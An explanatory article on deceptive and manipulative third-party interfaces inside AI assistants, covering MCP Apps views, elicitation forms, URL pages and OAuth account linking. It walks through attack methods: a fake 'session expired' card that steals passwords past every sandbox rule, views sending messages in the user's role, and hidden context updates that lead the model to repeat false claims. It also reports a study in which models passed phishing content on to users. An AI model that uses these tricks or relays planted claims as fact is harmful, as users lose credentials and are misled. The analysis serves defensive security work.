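# Deceptive and manipulative interfaces shown by third parties inside AI assistants

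## How outside companies come to show interfaces inside an AI assistant

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer mostly in text, but many now also display forms, maps, booking cards and small applications supplied by outside companies. These appear between messages in the conversation, and users can click on them and type into them. Users can then compare hotels or approve an expense report without leaving the chat. But the outside company also gets space on the screen where people expect to hear only from the assistant. It can use that space to copy the assistant's look, ask for a password or push the most expensive option, all without breaking any technical rules. How the interface gets onto the screen has a good deal of influence on whether users can defend themselves and what the companies that run assistants should do to protect them.

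### Hosts, servers, tools and views

The host is the application the user talks to. ChatGPT, Claude and some code editors with a built-in assistant are hosts. The host is the software around the language model, which writes the replies. It passes messages back and forth and controls what appears on screen.

A third-party server is an outside program that exchanges messages with the host through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. A server offers tools, which are functions the model can call to do things such as search a database or place an order. Each tool has a name and a description in ordinary language. Originally, a tool could return only text, images or data, and the host had to determine how to display them.

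MCP Apps, an official extension of the Model Context Protocol, lets the server also supply the interface, as a web page written in HTML. Each interface shown on the screen is called a view. The host displays the view in a sandboxed frame, where its code cannot read or change the page around it. According to the official guide to MCP Apps, this isolation is why hosts can show outside interfaces "without trusting the server author completely".

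### A hotel booking, step by step

Suppose a user has connected a hotel-booking company's server to an assistant and asks for a room in Lisbon for two nights in March, for under 150 euros. The steps below follow the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*.

Before the user types anything, the host connects to the server and receives a list of its tools. In that list, the hotel-search tool links to an HTML template for showing results. The host can fetch this template early, keep a copy and inspect it. The template doesn't yet contain any hotels, prices or photographs, which arrive with each search.

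The model then reads the request, selects the hotel-search tool based on its description and fills in the city, dates and price limit. The host sends the call to the server and loads the template into a sandboxed frame. Once the view signals that it has started, the host sends it the theme (light or dark), language, time zone, available space and device type (phone or desktop). The host can also send its own colours and typefaces so that the view matches the chat. ChatGPT has provided these in the standard form since May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. This feature is meant to keep the screen tidy, but it also makes an outside company's card easier to mistake for part of the assistant.

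Next the host delivers the search results to the view. The results can come in two parts, text for the model and separate data for the view, so that the model does not have to process material needed only for display. As a result, the user may see things the model never received.

Three hotels appear, and the user clicks on the second, at 120 euros a night. That click can go to several places, and the company's developers choose which:

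- The view can call another tool on the server, for instance to fetch the free rooms. The host relays the call, and the answer comes back to the view.
- It can post a message into the conversation, to which the model then replies.
- It can add a note to the model's context, such as "the user chose the second hotel", for the model to use later.
- It can ask the host to open a link to the company's website.

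Sources differ slightly on what happens when a user clicks something in the interface. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026) summarizes a keynote by Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef, who created the extension's forerunner. It describes the host routing each click back through the model, so that the assistant is informed of every action. The overview allows this, but also lets developers reserve a tool for the view alone and hide it from the model. It recommends doing so for refresh buttons, page controls and form submissions. If a user of such a tool asks the assistant a minute later whether she agreed to pay for breakfast, the model may have to answer using only whatever the server passed along.

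In the harmless version, nothing like this happens. The view posts her choice into the chat, the model repeats the dates and price in words, she follows a link and pays on the booking company's own site, and the host closes the view after giving it a moment to save its state. Even then, she asked only for a room, and the interface appeared because it came with the tool the model picked.

### Five routes to the user's eye

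A view is one of the ways an outside company can show the user something. These ways differ mainly in who composes the content and who displays it.

| Route | Who composes the content | Who draws it | In the hotel booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the assistant repeats | The server, then the model in its own words | The host | "The second hotel has the best reviews" |
| A form the host draws | The server supplies the question and the fields | The host | A box asking for the arrival date |
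| A declarative interface | The server describes the interface as data | The host, from its own approved components | A list of hotels in the host's usual card style |
| Server-supplied HTML (a view) | The server | The server's code, inside the frame | The company's own map, photographs and buttons |
| A web page outside the chat | The outside company | The browser | The payment page |

The form in the second row is part of elicitation, an MCP feature through which a server requests information from the user. Elicitation can also use the last route, in which the host opens a web page.

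The host gives up more control over what appears with each row down to the fourth, but the rows are not ranked by danger. With text, which looks like the mildest route, the model may well tone down a sales pitch before repeating it, but it may also repeat the pitch in its own voice, and then the user has no visible sign that the praise came from the hotel company. A web page outside the chat gives the company the most freedom, but the user can at least see an address bar again.

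Companies have their own reason to prefer HTML. Plain text removes a product's look and brand and leaves "a boring, flat database", in the Agentic AI Foundation's words. The first Model Context Protocol proposal for MCP Apps supported only HTML, on the grounds that every browser can display it and its security model is well understood. Native widgets and external web addresses were left for later versions. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to app submissions from developers, apps could at first sell physical goods only by linking to a website or a separate app, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025).

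### From MCP-UI to the July 2026 specification

Salomon began MCP-UI as an independent experiment in sending an interface over MCP. He and Yosef built it into an open-source project that Shopify, Postman, Hugging Face and others adopted. According to the foundation, the idea got little traction at an early summit, but four days later OpenAI, which had the largest audience in the field, released something very similar.

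OpenAI released the Apps SDK, a developer toolkit also built on MCP, in preview on 6 October 2025. *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (OpenAI, 2025) listed seven first partners, including Booking.com and Expedia, whose apps were available to logged-in users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Users could call an app by name, but ChatGPT could also suggest one unasked. For example, someone talking about buying a home might be shown the property site Zillow, with listings on a map. On first use, ChatGPT asked the user to connect the app and explained what data it might share. OpenAI told developers they could reach more than 800 million people "at just the right time". A card that appears while someone is planning a trip is valuable placement for a hotel company, and that commercial value is a large part of why deceptive design becomes a concern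 here.

By then, a company that wanted to appear in several assistants had to build a separate adapter for each. On 21 November 2025, MCP maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic, together with the creators of MCP-UI, proposed MCP Apps as a common standard. Meanwhile, on 17 December, OpenAI invited any developer to submit an app for review and opened its own directory where users could browse apps (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025).

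MCP Apps launched on 26 January 2026 as the first official extension of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to the announcement, hosts that support it are "running code you didn't write". The announcement advises users to vet servers thoroughly before connecting them, but few hotel guests are able to do so.

The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 changed the formal status of MCP Apps more than how it works. The maintainers' post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) describes the release as the largest revision since launch. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) explains that MCP Apps is now part of a framework of versioned extensions, so developers can add to it without changing the core protocol. MCP Apps remains optional, and if a host does not support it, the hotel search still works and returns text.

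Most well-known assistants support it. Claude, the open-source agent Goose and a test version of Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code supported it from the first day, and ChatGPT followed within weeks. By May 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix*, a community-maintained list, also included the code editor Cursor and the developer tools Postman and MCPJam. By July, the official guide had added Microsoft 365 Copilot, which brought outside interfaces into ordinary office software.

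ChatGPT's apps directory became "Plugins" in July 2026, according to the software vendor Alpic. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* defines a plugin as a bundle that can hold written instructions for the model, connections to outside accounts, and "extensions". Extensions include views in the conversation, forms, and full-screen apps that the user opens from an icon in the sidebar. ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant. After OpenAI's developer conference in September 2026, Shipper (2026) wrote in *Vibe Check* that extensions were full apps inside ChatGPT and that automatic recommendations in conversations would help users find them. By then the potential audience had reached 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

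Good numbers for the apps themselves are harder to find. Anthropic reported over 950 servers in Claude's directory in July 2026, with millions of daily users, but that count includes servers that return only text and excludes servers that people connect by hand. A single server can also offer any number of views, so the figure is a better guide to the scale of the business than to the number of interfaces a user might see.

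### Four sources of a bad interface

The November proposal for MCP Apps presents its safeguards mainly as defences against malicious servers. These safeguards are a sandbox, templates that hosts can review in advance, messages that hosts can log, and approval for actions that start in a view. The operator of a malicious server sets out to steal, for example by running a hotel company that exists only to collect card numbers. If the host catches the operator, it can remove the server without anyone losing anything of value.

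Deceptive and manipulative interfaces probably come much more often from honest companies with a commercial interest. The booking company is who it claims to be, and the guest gets her room. But the company earns more on some rooms than on others, so its interface lists those first, with larger photographs, and its "Continue" button adds breakfast without telling her. The code does only what an ordinary interface might do, so the sandbox has nothing to block. Removing the interface isn't an easy answer either, because users want the service.

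Sometimes the company is honest, but an attacker has taken over its server or something the server relies on. A view can load scripts from outside addresses that the server has declared, so the attacker may have compromised a supplier the user has never heard of. This case is awkward because the usual reasons for trust still apply. The company's name is correct, the host's review was sound when it took place, and the user may have had months of good experience with the company.

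The last source is a model that writes a bad interface without anyone intending harm. Claude can generate interfaces itself, and the Agentic AI Foundation reports that this feature runs on MCP Apps. Those interfaces are the host's own, but an outside company can also have a model write its interfaces, even a new one for each user. A model that learned page design from the commercial web could plausibly put a countdown clock or a pre-ticked insurance box on a booking page because booking pages often have them. If every user gets a slightly different page, the company may never see the one that misled somebody.

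Interfaces from these four sources can look identical on the screen. A user who sees a pre-ticked box, for example, cannot tell whether a fraudster, a sales department, an intruder or a language model put it there.

### Dark patterns, phishing and valid consent

People often confuse three terms used to describe what can go wrong between such an interface and its user. A dark pattern, or deceptive design, is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not make if informed and unpressured. The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010. Phishing means obtaining secrets or approvals by posing as someone the user trusts. Valid consent describes the user's decision rather than the interface. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Other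 areas of law have their own tests, based on a similar idea.

Phishing differs from a dark pattern in that the user is deceived about whom she is dealing with. A hotel view that shows a card in ChatGPT's style, with a prompt to sign in to ChatGPT again, is phishing. If the view carries the company's own name but shows "only one room left" when there are twenty, it is a dark pattern, because the user knows whom she is dealing with but is led to a choice she would otherwise not have made. A dark pattern can also work without a false statement, for example by listing the breakfast on the bill in accurate small print.

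Inside an assistant, dark patterns and phishing can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a company's interface labels its most profitable hotel "Recommended for you", in the assistant's typeface and directly under the assistant's reply. This dark pattern works partly because the user believes the assistant made the recommendation. Phishing usually relies on the same kind of confusion about identity, though the label asks for no secret and doesn't impersonate anyone outright.

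Consent can fail through either kind of deception. If an impostor obtains a user's approval, that approval is not informed, because the user was mistaken about who was asking. A box that was ticked in advance does not show that the user decided anything. Consent can also fail without deception. A user who has clicked through the same truthful, correctly labelled prompt forty times in a week may click through it again without reading it.

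## What the sandbox blocks and what it cannot judge

Users cannot tell from the screen who is behind an interface, so hosts rely first on technical containment, which treats all outside code alike. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), the MCP Apps specification, sets out the rules for this containment. The Model Context Protocol project lists the version of 26 January 2026 as stable, alongside a draft in development.

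The specification uses capitalised words to show how binding each rule is, as internet standards usually do. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a host can set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. Most of the requirements concern what a view's code can reach, while the rules about what the user sees and approves are mostly recommendations or options.

### Two frames and a list of addresses

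Browsers keep pages apart by origin, roughly the web address a page comes from. Code from one origin cannot read the pages, cookies or stored data of another. When the host is itself a web page, as ChatGPT is in a browser, it MUST place the view inside two nested frames, and the outer frame MUST have a different origin from the host. The host sends the view's HTML to the outer frame, which loads it into the inner frame and relays messages in both directions. If the view's code took over the outer frame, it would still have a different origin from the host, so it could not access the user's account. Desktop applications can omit the outer frame, but every host MUST display views in a sandboxed frame.

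The view can display anything inside its frame. The frame stops it from accessing the host's page, reading the host's cookies, or sending the user's browser to a different page, according to the Model Context Protocol's official guide. ChatGPT also blocks the browser's built-in pop-up dialogs, according to OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, so a view can only show a dialog box by drawing one inside its own frame.

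The next barrier is the content security policy, a browser-enforced list of the outside addresses that a page may load from or send to. If the server declares no addresses, the host MUST apply a default policy that forbids all outside connections, so the view can use only the code, styles and images that came with it. A server that needs more can declare addresses for exchanging data, loading images and scripts, and embedding other pages. The host MUST block any address the server has not declared, MAY block some that it has, and SHOULD warn users when a view needs outside addresses. For example, if a hotel company declared only a map supplier and a photo store, its view could load maps and photographs but could not send anything to an advertising network.

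The company writes this list itself, so the policy is a weak defence against a company that declares its own data-collecting address from the start, though it is a good one against an intruder who wants to send data somewhere new. The list also does not limit where pages embedded in the view send data because, as OpenAI explains, those pages follow their own policies. ChatGPT blocks embedding unless the developer declares the address, and it has separate rules on justifying and reviewing requests to embed pages.

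Everything else has to pass through the host as a structured message, which the host can check, log and refuse. The host MUST reject calls to tools that the server has not opened to views. It MAY also ask the user to approve a call first. ChatGPT is stricter about custom apps, which companies connect to their own workspaces. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), write operations (those that change something) are designed to always require the user's confirmation.

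Containment sometimes fails. *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack, since fixed, that escaped a similar frame around ChatGPT's previews of web pages. The company can repair a programming error of that kind once someone finds it, but there is no such error to repair when a view deceives people from inside an intact frame.

### Five threats and the answers to them

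The specification gives five examples of how attackers might use a view and lists its mitigations separately. The table below pairs the two according to what each mitigation does.

| Threat | Main mitigations | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious server supplies harmful HTML | The host reviews the template in advance and can block it; the frame contains the code | The review is for "obvious malicious patterns" |
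| A compromised view tries to escape the sandbox | A sandboxed frame and, for web hosts, a separate origin (both MUST) | Flaws in the browser or the host |
| A view tries to run tools without authorisation | The host MUST reject calls to tools closed to views, and MAY ask the user about others | Harmful calls to permitted tools |
| A view tries to send out the host's sensitive data | The frame shuts the view out of the host's page; the host MUST block undeclared addresses | Anything the user types into the view |
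| A view attempts phishing or social engineering | Hosts "should clearly indicate" the frame's boundaries | Users who miss the boundary or misread it |

A program can determine whether a view has broken a rule on escapes, unauthorised calls or leaks, for example by checking whether an address is on the list. No such test exists for phishing. The specification deals with phishing directly in two sentences under the heading "Other risks", after the four numbered mitigations. It states that a view "can still display misleading content" and advises hosts to mark the view's boundaries clearly. The "should" in that advice is in lower case, so by the usual convention it is weaker than a formal recommendation. The specification also doesn't define what counts as clear, so a thin grey line might be enough.

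Other mitigations can help a little. A reviewer might spot a crude imitation in a template, and logs can help investigators after a theft. In its whitepaper, OpenAI tells workspace administrators to watch for "misleading widget UIs that could encourage unsafe user actions" when they connect custom apps. OpenAI does not vet these apps, but it requires them to clearly identify their developer.

The host's label naming the company behind a view can also mislead users, if an attacker gets code into an honest company's view. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that an attacker could use a tool to store malicious code in a company's data, and that the code would run when another user's view displayed it. For instance, a poorly written booking view might run code hidden in a guest's review. The sandbox would keep that code away from the rest of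 the chat, but the code could redraw the whole hotel card, and the label would still name the hotel company.

### A false "session expired" card

Suppose a thief runs the hotel-booking server. A user asks for a room in Lisbon, and a card appears where she expected hotels. It has the same background, typeface and buttons as the rest of the chat, and it reads "Your session has expired. Enter your password to continue". She has seen messages like this on dozens of websites, so she types the password for her assistant account and clicks "Continue". The card shows a spinning circle, then three hotels. She thinks she has signed back in and the search has worked.

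Meanwhile the view has called a tool on its own server, perhaps named "resume session", with her password attached as ordinary text. The thief now has it. Each of the specification's protections was working at the time:

- The view stayed in its frame. It read nothing from the host's page and drew only inside its own rectangle, where the specification allows any content.
- It opened no outside connection. The card works even under the default policy, because the password travels through the host, along the same route as a click on a hotel.
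- The tool belonged to the same server, which had opened it to views, so the host had no grounds for rejecting the call.
- The message was well formed, and the host could log it. The log would show a routine call with a short piece of text attached, and might now contain the password as well.
- The host received the template in advance and could inspect it. But the template needs only a heading, a field and a button, since the words "session expired" can arrive later with the search results.
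- Approval of the call was optional. If the host had asked, the user would have seen a request to let the hotel tool resume her session, which is what she thought she was doing.
- The host drew a border around the card and put the company's name above it, and both were accurate.

The model is unlikely to intervene either. If the thief makes the tool available only to the view, the host MUST leave it off the list it gives the model. The company's request for her password may then never reach the model, the only participant that could point out that a hotel company has no reason to ask for it.

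If the thief changed the card's text to "Enter your booking reference", the card would be an ordinary, useful form, but every technical step would stay the same. The theft depends on who the user thinks is asking, and the browser has no information about that. The host could refuse to display password fields, but a developer can make an ordinary text field show dots. A rule against this card therefore has to address what the card means to a reader, so a person or a program has to interpret it. The MCP Apps specification has no such rule, although a host can add its own.

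Attackers already use imitation login windows on ordinary websites. *Fake AI Marketing Sites Put a Browser Inside Your Browser* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports on sites that impersonate ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's Muse. These sites draw a false browser window inside the page to steal passwords and login codes for advertising accounts. A careful visitor could still check the real address bar at the top of the screen. That check is less useful to the user with the hotel card, because she is on her assistant's page and the address bar shows its correct address.

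### Features that blur the boundary

If a clear boundary is the main defense against phishing, hosts should make views look different from the conversation around them. But several features in the specification, all with legitimate uses, help a view blend into the conversation or act through it.

| Feature | Honest use | Rule for the host |
|---|---|---|
| Host colours and fonts | The card is readable in light and dark mode and suits the chat | Optional |
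| No visible border | A map or chart sits in the conversation without a box around it | None; the server only states a preference |
| Full-screen or floating display | Editors and dashboards get more room; a timer stays in sight | MUST NOT use a mode the view does not support; MAY decline a request for one |
| Messages in the user's role | A click on "Book" moves the conversation on | SHOULD add the message and keep the role; MAY ask the user first |
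| Updates to the model's context | The model knows which hotel the user selected | SHOULD give the update to the model; MAY display it to the user |

#### Colours, fonts and borders

The specification names more than seventy style values that a host can pass to a view, covering colours, fonts, text sizes, rounded corners and shadows. These include the host's warning and danger colours, so the false card could appear in the same shade as the host's own alerts. OpenAI also offers developers a library of ready-made buttons, cards and input fields that match ChatGPT's.

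A thief could copy all of this from a screenshot, so withholding the styles would not stop anyone determined. Sharing them does make imitation easier, and keeps it accurate when the host changes its design. Withholding them might do more to weaken honest companies' labels, such as the hotel's "Recommended for you", which owe part of their effect to the assistant's typeface. But the chat would then be full of clashing styles, some of them hard to read in dark mode. The specification rejects a complete shared design system as "too prescriptive" and leaves out spacing because layouts break when it changes.

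The specification lets a server state a preference for no visible border or background around its view, but it also advises hosts to make the boundary clear. The host can ignore the server's preference. If the server states none, the host uses its own default, which can differ between assistants. A user who learns from one assistant that outside content appears in a box may mistake an unboxed card in another for the assistant's own content. Even a consistent border protects only people who notice it, and research on browsers suggests that many do not.

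A preview version of the Model Context Protocol's *Design Guidelines* goes further in making apps blend in. It advises developers to make an app read as "a continuation of the chat" and to leave its brand name out of the content, because hosts typically draw a title bar with the app's name and the server it came from. A good argument for this is that users have one reliable place to look for the name if only the host writes it. But the guidelines only describe the title bar as typical, and where a host leaves it out, a view that follows the advice has no name on it.

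The app's name in the title bar also comes from information that the server supplies. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT labels a view in the conversation with the app's name and icon, but this label can mislead users if the name is misleading. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes attackers who exploited a name on ChatGPT's own website. They created a custom GPT, a version of the chatbot that anyone can publish, and called it "Plus 5.6" so that it sounded like an official model. It sent people to a fake security check, where they were told to run a command that could install software able to watch their screen and webcam. That case did not involve MCP Apps, but a server named "Account Security" could mislead users in the same way unless the host checked names.

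#### Full-screen and floating views

A view normally appears inline, between messages. It can also request the full screen, or a floating panel that stays visible while the conversation goes on. The host can refuse, since it has "final say over its own UI", according to the Model Context Protocol's overview. But the specification does not require the user to approve the change, or state which of the host's own controls must stay visible.

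In full screen, a view may cover the assistant's whole interface, leaving no visible boundary between the two. The thief could then draw a fake conversation, with the assistant's name at the top, a message box at the bottom and a polite explanation of why the user has to sign in again. A floating panel can stay on screen after the user has moved on from hotels to her bank statement, so its request for a password might seem to belong to the new subject. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may display floating views in full screen on phones, so a panel that leaves the conversation visible on a laptop could hide it on a phone.

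An inline view can gain some of the same advantage by growing. The host can fix the view's height or set a maximum, but if it does neither, the specification lets the view set its own height without limit. A host that allows flexible sizes MUST adjust the frame when the view reports a new size. A tall enough view could push the assistant's words, the border and the label off the screen.

#### Messages in the user's name

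A view posts messages to the conversation in the user's role, as if she had typed them. The host SHOULD add each message and keep that role. It MAY ask for her consent, but the specification does not require a click beforehand or a label showing that the message came from a view. A view could therefore post "I accept the non-refundable rate" while the user was still reading the conditions, and the transcript would show her agreeing to it if she later disputed the booking.

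These messages can also give a view indirect access to tools on other servers. A view can call tools only on its own server, so the hotel card cannot open the user's email directly. But the model may have access to her email, calendar and other connected services, and it tends to treat a message sent in her role as her request. The official Model Context Protocol guide presents something close to this as an advantage. An app can request an outcome, such as scheduling a meeting, and the host carries it out with the user's other tools, subject to her consent. This saves work when a booking company wants to add a stay to her calendar, but a dishonest company could use the same route to request a search of her inbox for competing offers. The host's check on the email tool would then be the main protection left.

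#### Notes that only the model sees

A view can also change the model's context without posting a message in the chat. According to the January launch announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), an app can "quietly update the model's context for later", which an ordinary embedded page cannot do. The host SHOULD pass the update to the model in later turns, but showing it to the user is optional (MAY). An update does not trigger a reply. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiUpdateModelContextRequest*, a reference page for developers, hosts typically hold updates until the user's next message and pass on only the latest one.

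An accurate update may only record which hotel the user clicked on, and displaying every update would fill the chat. But the company writes the updates, and the specification does not require them to be true. A view could send an update saying that the user "wants breakfast included", and the assistant might base its next suggestion on a preference she never expressed.

In the password example, the view could add a note to the model's context saying that the user's session had expired and that she had signed in again. If she then asked the assistant why it had wanted her password, the model might repeat the note as fact. She would then get the false story from the source she trusted most, and unless the host displays context updates, she could not see that the hotel company had supplied it.

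## Requests for passwords, payments and account access

A third-party server often has a good reason to ask for payment or account access. A hotel company, for example, needs payment for a room, and it needs access to the user's calendar if she wants her stay added there. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server can properly make such requests through a form that the host draws, a web page that the host opens, or an account-linking screen run by a real provider such as Google or Microsoft. A thief who shows a false "session expired" card avoids all three routes.

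A deceptive form or web page misleads the user about where her password or other secret is going. On an account-linking screen, she can give the wrong party access to her account even when the page is genuine and its address is correct.

### Forms that the host draws

Suppose the hotel company's server needs to find out, halfway through a booking, when the guest will arrive. Under elicitation, it replies to the host with a list of fields and a short message explaining what it needs. The host draws the form, the user fills it in, and the host repeats the original call with her answers. The fields can hold text, numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a list, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), a page of the July 2026 specification. The server supplies the words but no layout, pictures or code, so it has much less room to imitate a sign-in window than it would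 in a view.

Servers MUST NOT use these forms to request passwords, access tokens, payment credentials or API keys (secret codes that let one program use another). The ban covers secrets that "grant access or authorize transactions". It does not cover names, email addresses or usernames, which servers may request. A passport number is harder to classify because it doesn't give access to an account by itself but is valuable to an identity thief.

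A dishonest server can break this rule, and the host has limited ways to detect this. The host receives the message and field labels before it displays the form, so it could reject a field called "password". But it can't determine what a vaguely labelled field is for, and the specification doesn't require hosts to check forms for forbidden requests. *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation*, a guide from the web-hosting company Vercel, warns that a manipulated server could request an API key in an ordinary-looking form, and that the model "cannot reliably refuse it on the user's behalf".

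The host's own duties are easier to guarantee, because developers can build the controls into the host once and a dishonest server can't remove them. The host MUST make clear which server is asking, offer ways to decline and cancel, and let the user review and change her answers before sending them. But the user still has to read the server's name and notice when it doesn't fit the request.

Being able to refuse a request protects users less than it appears to, for two reasons. First, a server can set default answers, and the Model Context Protocol specification says that hosts that support defaults SHOULD fill them in, so a yes-or-no box for breakfast can appear already ticked in the host's own style. Second, the specification distinguishes closing a form from declining it, and suggests that the server might "prompt again later" after the user closes one. The November 2025 version advised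 hosts to limit how often servers could ask. The July 2026 page omits that advice, so a host could follow it fully and still let a server ask repeatedly.

### Tests with malicious servers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, studied what a server can do when its developer is the attacker and everyone else acts in good faith. They sorted attacks into twelve categories by the part of the server that carries them, and built one working malicious server for each category. They ran most of the tests in three hosts: Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor, and a host they built with the open-source framework fast-agent. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each attack 15 times for each pairing of host and model, each time in a new conversation. They counted an attack as successful if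 the server achieved its aim without the host or the model stopping it.

Six of the twelve servers that Zhao and colleagues tested succeeded in every trial. One of the six represents attacks hidden in a tool's code, a category that includes elicitation abuse. In the paper's example of elicitation abuse, a restaurant-booking tool announces a lottery for a free meal and tells the user to enter their government ID number to claim the prize. Zhao and colleagues report no separate result for elicitation, so the 100% success rate for the category doesn't show how often such forms succeed. They attribute the category's result to hosts not checking whether a tool's code does what the server claims.

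Their closest test used an MCP prompt, a ready-made request that the server offers and the user selects. Claude Desktop displayed the malicious prompt's input form, which had fields for sensitive information the prompt didn't need. The test involved no users, so it shows that a host will display such a form but not how many people would fill it in.

Another result suggests that a server could avoid the rules for forms by getting the assistant to relay its request in ordinary text. In the category for harmful tool output, which includes phishing links, every model passed the malicious content on to the user in every trial. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be more careful, but part of the failure came from the hosts, which gave the models tool output without filtering it.

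Zhao and colleagues also generated 120 malicious servers, ten per category, and tested two open-source scanners on them. mcp-scan flagged only four. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to inspect a server's files, found all ten servers with malicious start-up code but only two of the ten that attacked through tool output. It found five of the ten in the category that includes prompts asking for needless personal information. Like the sandbox, the scanners detect bad code more easily than misleading words.

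### Web pages that the host opens

Until November 2025, the elicitation feature had no safe way to collect a secret. Barbettini and Dawson (2025) argued in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* that this gap pushed servers towards insecure practices such as requesting API keys through forms. They proposed that the host open a web page instead, where the user gives the secret directly to the site. Payments were another reason for the proposal, because anyone who handles card details has to meet the card industry's security rules, and they did not want to put that burden on every host.

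For the hotel booking, the server sends the address of its payment page and a message explaining why the user should open it. The host MUST show the user the full address and get her consent before opening the page, and MUST NOT load it in advance. It SHOULD highlight the domain, the part of the address that identifies the site, and SHOULD warn about suspicious addresses, such as those that use letters from other alphabets to resemble familiar names.

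The host MUST then open the page so that neither the host nor the model can read it or see what the user types. This keeps her card number out of the conversation and the host's logs, but it also means the host can't notice when the page is a copy of somebody else's sign-in page. The host doesn't learn directly what happened on the page either, since the "accept" message it sends to the server records only that she agreed to open it. Most of the host's protection therefore has to work before she opens the page.

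In the specification's example of safe use, the server presents its form "on a domain the user trusts", but a host cannot know which domains a particular user trusts or whether that trust is justified. The host can correctly display an address that belongs to a thief. Vercel notes that look-alike domains remain a phishing risk with this method. Unfamiliar domains are also a problem, because a guest may know her bank's address but is unlikely to know which payment company a small hotel in Lisbon uses.

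| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Never request credentials in a form | Server | The server's honesty; the host can catch obvious requests |
| Name the requesting server | Host | Software can display the name; the user has to read it |
| Offer ways to decline and cancel | Host | Software |
| Avoid clickable links in forms | Server and host | Software, because the host can show any link as plain text |
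| Show the full address and ask before opening it | Host | Software can do both; the user has to judge the address |
| Keep the page's contents from the host and the model | Host | Software |
| Use a secure page on a trustworthy site | Server | The server's honesty and the user's attention |

These rules protect people only in hosts that implement elicitation. In Vercel's comparison from August 2026, Visual Studio Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex supported both forms and web pages, Goose supported forms only, and Claude.ai supported neither. The comparison leaves out ChatGPT. If a host doesn't support web pages, a server that needs a secret from the user has to request it another way, such as through a link in its text. Some honest developers may put the request in a form or a view instead, and users who get used to that will find it harder to recognise a dishonest request.

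The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard for communication between AI agents and the applications people use them in, bases its elicitation feature on the July 2026 MCP specification. It has the same requirements to identify the requester, let the user refuse and show the destination.

### A genuine page and the wrong recipient

Account linking lets one company use parts of a person's account at another company without learning her password. Most services do this through a standard called OAuth. Assistants use it when the host needs access to the user's account with the hotel company, and when the hotel company's server needs access to something held elsewhere, such as her Google calendar. In the second case, the server can use elicitation to send her to the linking page.

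Suppose a user agrees to connect her Google calendar. The browser opens Google's own site, where she signs in, so only Google receives her password. Google shows her which application is requesting access and what it would be allowed to do, such as read and change her calendar. If she clicks "Allow", Google sends a short-lived code to a return address linked to that application. The application exchanges the code for an access token, which lets it use the account within the permissions she approved.

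The same steps work if the application belongs to a thief who has given it a harmless name. The sign-in is real and the list of permissions is accurate. The user is wrong only about who will receive them. The usual advice against phishing, to check the address, doesn't help her because the page really is at Google's address.

Criminals already trick people into granting account access outside AI assistants. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) warns of attacks since late 2025 on prominent people, their relatives and their acquaintances. The attackers pose as officials or journalists in a messaging app and send a link, supposedly to a shared file. The link leads to a real provider's permission screen for an application that the attackers control. Once the victim approves it, the attackers can read her email and send messages from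 her account without her password or a second login code. To shut them out, she has to remove the application in her account's security settings, because changing her password doesn't end its access.

An assistant could make a request like this more believable. A user who has just asked to add a hotel stay to her calendar already has a reason to link an account, whereas a stranger's message would have to give her one. She expects a permission screen, and she may not check whether the application named on it belongs to the hotel company.

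Account linking can also go wrong when every company involved is honest. The elicitation specification describes an attacker who starts a linking request with an honest server and sends the resulting URL to another user of that server. The second user approves the request, thinking she is connecting her own account, and the server attaches her account to the attacker's profile. The specification requires servers to check that the person who approves the request is the person who started it. The host can't see whether a server makes that check, and the approval page may look normal to the victim.

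In a related failure, the user may see no approval page at all. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes this risk for servers that connect many applications to a provider under one shared identity. If the provider has a record that the user approved that identity, it might not ask her again when an attacker's application connects through the same server. The document therefore requires these servers to show their own approval page for each new application before passing its request to the provider.

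### What approval pages leave out

A user can spot the wrong recipient only if the page includes details that could reveal it. *Security Best Practices* requires these servers to show the application's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the approval. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gives developers similar advice and also tells them to prevent anyone from forging the page or embedding it in another one. The name is probably the least reliable of these details, since an application that registers itself can choose a misleading one.

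The address an approval is sent to is better evidence of which program is asking, but programs on a user's own computer often share the address "localhost", which means "this computer" and looks the same whichever program is using it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that publishing an application's identity online can't by itself prevent impersonation at that address. It recommends an extra warning on the approval page, which leaves the decision to the user.

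*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined authentication on 7,973 live servers on the public internet, found through two search engines for internet-connected systems. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations and seemed to hold nothing sensitive, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records.

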